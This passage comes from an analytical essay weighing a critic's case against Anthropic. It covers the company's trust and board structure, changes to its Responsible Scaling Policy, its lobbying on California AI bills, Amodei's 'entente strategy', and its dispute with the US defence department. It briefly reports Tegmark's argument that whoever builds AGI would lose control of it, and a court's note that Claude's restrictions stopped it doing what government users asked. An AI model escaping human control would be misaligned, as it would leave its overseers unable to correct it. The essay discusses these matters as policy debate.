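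Ellen thought the trustees had wasted this power. They had elected Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, and Anthropic welcomed both for their experience building large technology companies. The one director with some background in safety, Luke Muehlhauser, had left a year earlier, and the trust itself had had empty seats for almost two years.

Hatfield-Dodds said it is simply false that the company's leaders control board appointments. He said the trust is entitled to appoint a majority of the board, and that changing this would require either the trust's approval or extremely difficult amendments. Trustees also give their views on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. He described the trust as a backstop that keeps the company to its mission and leaves daily management to others.

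Hatfield-Dodds's opponent in the thread accepted that the trustees had formal power but doubted that they used it. The opponent argued that the appointees lacked expertise in AI safety and did not work full time, and that Anthropic seemed to have encouraged an article in Time that reassured investors that the trust's influence was limited. Hatfield-Dodds answered that the article was materially wrong, that the trust had no deadline for appointments, and that taking a few months to find the right person is normal. He had spent about a decade on nonprofit boards and related committees, and was frustrated that forum critics did not understand how such bodies work. The opponent replied that normal practice would be dramatically insufficient here, because boards usually do much less than their stated purpose suggests. Still, the opponent considered Anthropic the best governed of the companies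 trying to build AGI, and credited its executives rather than the trust.

The membership has changed a lot since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
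- Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October

The trust's fifth seat is empty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees clearly cover the last three areas, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

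In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October 2026. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two, and the investor Yasmin Razavi held a third. The trust controlled the other four and had appointed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan to three of them. The fourth was empty because Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. If the trust's three appointees had disagreed with the other three directors, the vote would have been tied, and the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. The trust could therefore have lost a vote despite controlling most of the seats, though it could have prevented this by filling the empty one.

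Narasimhan is a physician who runs the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it stressed that he had overseen more than 35 new medicines in one of the world's most regulated industries. Ellen had cited the approval of medical products as a model for AI, so the appointment partly addresses his criticism.

The planned listing would also give the seven co-founders joint control of 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, through a single new share held by their own company. Lichtenberg reports that this share lapses once the company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The trust would still elect most directors, but the newsletter Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and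 employees together can overrule the trust. Before the filing, Fortune (2026) described a law paper's claim that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The terms may still change, since Anthropic followed the filing with *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in November.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from outside shareholders who want faster profits, but Ellen is worried about the founders, and it makes their position more secure. The trust does have considerable formal power, as Hatfield-Dodds says. But there is no public example of the trustees using it against the founders' wishes, so Ellen's doubts remain reasonable.

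### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The RSP sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. The first version, published in September 2023, defined ASL-2, which covered Anthropic's models at the time, and ASL-3. Anthropic also committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Setting the next rules in advance prevents a company from writing them to suit a model it already wants to sell.

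In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not publicly defined ASL-4, though it said it had ruled out that the model needed that level. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. Under an October 2024 revision, the spokesperson said, the levels stood for increasingly strict sets of safeguards, which Anthropic no longer had to define ahead of time. Anthropic therefore broke no rule in force at the release, because it had already withdrawn its promise to define levels ahead of time, but anyone who had relied on that promise in 2023 did not get what it offered. Ellen concluded that Anthropic can change its internal policy at any time, and on this evidence he was right.

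Version 3 of the policy, in 2026, went further and dropped the commitment to pause. A forum critic asked Hatfield-Dodds whether this crossed the line he had set in writing. The critic anticipated the defence that Anthropic had followed its procedure for making changes, but objected that the procedure can't make Anthropic trustworthy if the policy was always going to change once it became too burdensome.

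In the *Core views*, Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an independent organisation evaluate its models. Version 3 of its policy weakened the first commitment. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the second, since METR now assesses the company using internal data, although Anthropic decides how much of the evidence the public sees. The policy still has some thresholds, and Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026 that it had met the one for AI-accelerated progress. It based this more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed.

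Ellen also objects to the policy's influence on others. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the organisers asked leading companies to outline policies of this kind, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published their own. This is good evidence for Anthropic's "race to the top", the idea that a safety-minded competitor pulls its rivals towards better practices. Ellen considers this influence harmful because he thinks the policies required too little and delayed regulation. He quotes Siméon Campos, who found core parts of ordinary risk management missing and would have started from existing international standards. Paul Christiano, by then a trustee, thought such policies made effective regulation more likely, but insisted they were no substitute for it. If rivals do follow Anthropic's example, they may also drop the pause, as Anthropic did.

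### What Anthropic asked of California

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times what Anthropic had planned for its frontier model in the leaked pitch. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety and security protocols, and allowed the state to sue for large penalties over inadequate protocols even if nobody had been harmed yet.

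Anthropic opposed the bill in that form. It wanted deterrence instead of enforcement before any harm occurred, with companies choosing their own protocols and facing liability after a catastrophe. It argued that AI safety was too young a field to have established best practices. Its own leaders had spent months on the RSP, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had uncovered many ambiguities. It also feared that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might burden start-ups without preventing harm.

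Ellen calls the bill's demands light because it asked only for "reasonable care". But the version Anthropic objected to set a stricter standard, requiring tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. Ellen has a better reply on best practices, which is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices already require manufacturers to define what a product is for and prove it safe for that use. Anthropic could answer that a general-purpose model has no single use to certify. Anthropic took that as a reason to let companies experiment first, but Ellen concludes that such a model shouldn't be released.

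One AI-lab employee who supported the bill thought a law could require every developer to have something like an RSP without fixing its contents, but that freezing the ideas of 2023 into law would have been a serious mistake. The commenter who listed explanations for the frontier pledge found Anthropic's position inconsistent because it had argued both that nobody yet knew how to write a good protocol and that a company's liability should depend on how good its protocol was. The commenter also said that Anthropic had pushed to remove a clause protecting whistleblowers. Max Tegmark accused Anthropic of proposing amendments that touched every committee's remit so that each committee would have another chance to kill the bill.

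After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic gave it qualified support in a letter from Amodei to Governor Gavin Newsom. Supporters welcomed the letter as one of the most important developments in the bill's favour, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Overall, the episode supports Ellen's charge, because Anthropic worked to remove the part of the bill that would have let the state act before a disaster. However, Anthropic did not try to escape all regulation, and its late support had some value.

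In 2025 Amodei wrote an op-ed against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Ellen called this a major contribution but complained that it came three weeks after the proposal. He later added that Anthropic's staff had also spoken to senators. Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard similar to the RSP, and wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". Anthropic had used much the same words against SB 1047, so Ellen reasonably took the wording as opposition to any state law as demanding as SB 1047.

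On September 8, 2025, within days of Ellen's post, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The endorsement weakens any claim that Anthropic resists all binding rules, but not Ellen's narrower claim, because SB 53 is a transparency law and companies still write their own frameworks.

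### Federal bills and slowing down

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three tougher proposals before the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that it is open to having evaluators work inside the company. Approval before release is close to what Anthropic opposed in 2024, so its response to the MONITOR Act would be a better test of Ellen's charge than SB 53 was.

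Anthropic has always said more about slowing down than it has committed to. It wrote in the *Core views* that it might prefer AI to transform society over centuries instead of years or decades. It also wrote that if safety turned out to be nearly unsolvable, Anthropic would sound the alarm and might support halting progress. It added that signs of this could be hard to spot, so people should act as though it may be true unless they have sufficient evidence that it isn't. METR's October 2026 review called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which is a reason for great caution by Anthropic's 2023 standard.

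Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could hold safety talks, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Chatbot subscribers filed the lawsuit, alleging that the companies' leaders had broken competition law by publicly supporting a slowdown, so the legal worry had some basis. But Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver, and in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

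The request weakens Ellen's picture of a company that only wants fewer constraints, since an agreed slowdown would bind Anthropic too. Mowshowitz, however, reads the filing as a refusal to slow down alone, and Carlsmith's argument that rivals will go ahead regardless is a respectable reason for such a refusal. But the offer doesn't restrict Anthropic until the others accept it, and the company has meanwhile taken on roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, by Mowshowitz's count.

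## "Machines of Loving Grace", the democratic coalition and military work

Another of Amodei's reasons for not slowing down alone is that he wants democracies to have the most powerful AI before authoritarian states do. He explained this in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how well the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI" could go. He uses that term instead of AGI for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work for weeks on its own, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026.

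Most of the essay is about what such a system could do for people. Amodei is most confident about biology. He thinks about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. He hopes this would defeat most diseases, and that neuroscience would do something similar for mental health. For poor countries, his "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth, which would raise incomes about sixfold in a decade. He is less sure about work. He thinks people can find meaning without being the best at anything, but he does not know how they will earn a living once AI does everything more cheaply. He suspects a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

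Amodei does not expect AI to advance peace and democracy in the way he expects it to improve health and reduce poverty. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and better surveillance and propaganda mostly help autocrats, so he thinks democracies need a plan.

### The entente strategy

Amodei calls his plan an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American think tank known for military research. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would scale quickly to get a clear lead, even a temporary one, and use that lead to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick). It would also offer a share in AI's benefits (the carrot) to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme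 of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest than fighting a stronger opponent.

Amodei supports this strategy because he thinks authoritarian states with the best AI could overpower everyone else and repress their own people more thoroughly than any government does now. If the strategy worked, democracies might turn a short lead into a lasting one, and could get uncensored information to people living under dictatorships. He calls the strategy his "current guess" and says it would be very difficult.

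The strategy matters for Ellen's critique because it calls for speed. Ellen attributes three reasons for scaling to Amodei's group at OpenAI, and the strategy adds a fourth, that democracies must scale quickly to stay ahead of dictatorships. Ellen could have quoted Amodei's published recommendation to accelerate, but he would still have had to show that the reason for it was a bad one.

### Gulf money and defence contracts

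Ellen does not discuss any of this. He names the essay only once, in a quotation from a news report, and never uses the word "entente". The report was about a private memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in 2025. Amodei had decided to seek investment from Gulf sovereign wealth funds, and he expected people to accuse him of hypocrisy. The journalist compared this with the essay's line that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

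In the memo, Amodei opposed large training clusters in the Middle East and sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments any part of AI's supply chain. Investors would not get any part of it, but he admitted that the promise of future funding could give them "soft power" and make their other requests harder to resist. He planned to see how much he could raise without agreeing to those requests, probably "many billions", and then keep refusing them.

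The distinction is consistent with the essay, since a coalition that takes its rivals' money to build its own AI has not armed them. But the plan depends on Anthropic refusing its funders later, when it might need them more. Anthropic has already given up a demanding commitment to pause, so Ellen has some reason for doubt.

Ellen's evidence on military work begins in November 2024, when Anthropic joined Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for armies and intelligence agencies, in offering Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic later that month, and Ellen asks whether it would have done so if Anthropic had turned the military down. In June 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It also won a $200 million defence contract to prototype "frontier AI capabilities". Ellen guesses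 that Anthropic's leaders would try to keep Claude from being used to choose targets, but he points out that they would know little about what agencies did with it on classified networks.

He also notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and an investor in drone companies, invested in Anthropic, and that Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, used to be an Anthropic trustee. These looser connections are better evidence that the people know each other than that any of them influenced another. Ellen overlooks a more relevant link, which is that the strategy in Amodei's essay is roughly the same as the one in the RAND paper.

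Ellen thinks no company committed to safety should build systems used to kill people, so he counts all of this against Anthropic. Amodei includes military superiority among his aims, and supplying the US military follows from what he wrote. The contracts are therefore consistent with the essay, even if they are objectionable for other reasons.

Ellen's complaint about Anthropic's silence is harder to dismiss. He writes that Anthropic worked with a surveillance contractor to help American intelligence agencies analyse data, but had never raised the danger of AI-assisted authoritarianism in the United States or campaigned about runaway autonomous warfare. He suggests that warnings about mass automation help Anthropic with investors, while warnings about its own government would lose it business, though he is "not super confident" that this is the motive.

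The 2024 essay mostly supports Ellen's point about Amodei's silence, since it did not warn that an American government might use AI against Americans. Amodei wrote that the struggle between democracy and autocracy goes on inside every country, but he was optimistic that AI would favour democracy everywhere once democracies controlled the best AI. A commenter under Ellen's post objected that racing turns the "good" side into the bad one, and nothing in the entente strategy would prevent that.

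Ellen sees the silence as part of a pattern in which Anthropic campaigns on risks that are cheap to address. His examples are model welfare, where the remedy was to let Claude end abusive chats, and bioweapons, where Anthropic filters Claude's answers instead of documenting its training data thoroughly. He says Anthropic avoids issues that would be costly to address, such as the income that writers and artists are losing now, and he criticises Amodei for claiming not to know whether AI raises or lowers energy use overall. The criticism about energy is fair. But a cheap remedy can be the right one, and a filter that stopped a biological attack would be worth having whatever it cost. Amodei has also supported costly measures. In his next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he backed progressive taxation to deal with job losses and inequality, and said the tax could target AI companies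 in particular.

### What Amodei wrote about democracies in 2026

That essay came out on January 26, 2026, less than five months after Ellen's post. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes it as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, and it covers the dangers that the earlier essay left out. In a section on the use of AI to seize power, Amodei ranks the actors he worries about. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second, ahead of both AI companies and undemocratic countries with large data centres.

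He writes that AI tools need very few people to run them, so a government could get around the safeguards that stop it from using its army and spies against its own population. He says these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines". In the United States, he argues, the Constitution would probably not stop the government from recording every conversation in a public place, and AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil liberties laws against this, perhaps a constitutional amendment. He thinks autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracies, but fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

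This is the kind of warning that Ellen said Anthropic never gave. It came after his post, so it doesn't show that he was wrong in 2025. But Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and a mildly good sign about the company. Ellen could answer that Amodei does not name the democracies whose safeguards are eroding, still puts China first among the threats, and still wants to arm democracies with AI. Anthropic had also lost little by disagreeing with the government up to then. Amodei reports that many people had told him to stop contradicting it on AI regulation and export controls, in case it treated Anthropic badly, but that the company's valuation rose more than sixfold during the year of these disagreements.

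He also accepts the commenter's objection, at least as a danger, writing that the tools democracies need against autocracies could create tyranny at home if taken too far. His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. A month later, Anthropic tried to hold the US government to part of this rule.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

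In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei refused on February 26, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, Fortune reported. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using it in defence work.

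The refusal is strong evidence against Ellen's explanation, because a company that kept quiet about American authoritarianism to protect its business would hardly have risked this dispute. When Amodei refused, he knew that the government had threatened the label and might also invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the limits. He argued publicly that the law had not caught up with AI, since agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He also wrote that Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included the two uses. If so, Anthropic was already restricting its military customer when Ellen wrote his post.

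Much of the rest of the statement supports Ellen. Amodei stressed that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks, and that the military used Claude widely, including for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he accepted lawful foreign intelligence work. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are not reliable enough and proper oversight does not yet exist, and he had offered to help the department with research to make such weapons more reliable. Ellen feared that Anthropic would end up contributing to automated kill chains, the steps between finding a target and striking it, and this statement gives him better grounds for that fear than the Palantir partnership did.

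The courts have disagreed about the government's response. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a federal judge in California found in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25, in a separate case about a different rule, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk label by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. So Anthropic could limit some uses on classified networks without being able to see them, which partly answers Ellen's worry.

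The opinion also mentions a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation then under way. This seems to conflict with Amodei's claim that Anthropic had never objected to a military operation, though a disagreement about contract terms is not necessarily an objection. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will.

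The dispute exposes a gap in the entente strategy, regardless of how the case ends. The strategy requires close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, but Amodei did not explain in 2024 what a company should do if its own government wants powers he considers undemocratic. Anthropic could refuse, but the department had said it would contract only with companies that accept any lawful use, and Amodei promised to help it move smoothly to another supplier. One company's refusal therefore does little to prevent the surveillance. Preventing it would require the laws he called for in January, or a similar refusal from the other suppliers.

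### Other critics of the success stories

Critics attack different parts of AI companies' accounts of how things could turn out well. Ellen attacks the founders' record, so a reader could agree with all of his criticism and still favour the entente strategy with other people in charge.

Tegmark criticized the strategy itself in a 2024 essay on what he called the "entente delusion". He argues that nobody can win such a race because nobody knows how to control AGI, so a democracy that built it first would lose control of it just as a dictatorship would. If he is right, the founders' good intentions make no difference. Ellen largely agrees about control, but he spends most of his post on what the founders did.

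Amodei defended the strategy in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue, and he sees no way to make them stop. He also thinks falling behind would be dangerous. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader may become very hard to catch, and defending against AI-directed drones or cyberattacks would require comparably powerful AI. He isn't sure that even nuclear weapons would deter a country with a large lead, because its AI might find ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines. But he does not want democracies to develop AI as fast as possible. If they denied autocracies chips for a few years, they could use some of their lead to build AI more carefully, while shared laws and industry standards restrained the companies competing within the democracies.

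This is a serious answer to anyone who wants democracies to stop unilaterally. It also resembles Amodei's plan for a safety lead at OpenAI, which failed partly because his team published its methods. Export controls could protect a lead better than OpenAI did, because a chip factory is much harder to copy than a paper. However, Amodei expects China to make its own chips eventually.

It is unclear whether anyone would use the time for safety. Amodei complained in January that US policymakers had largely rejected both the export controls and the regulation he wanted. Without common rules, American companies will use up the lead competing with each other, and Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI would use it up faster. Tegmark's objection also stands unless a few extra years are enough to learn how to control AGI. Amodei thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act carefully,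 but he calls training AI systems "more an art than a science".

The late-2025 post "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy" is about whether the leaders were candid and whether the company's later actions matched what they told people. Their candour would matter even if the entente strategy were sound and the founders' years at OpenAI were excusable, because much of the strategy would be carried out through classified contracts and private talks between companies and governments. The public would have to take the leaders' word for how they were using the lead.
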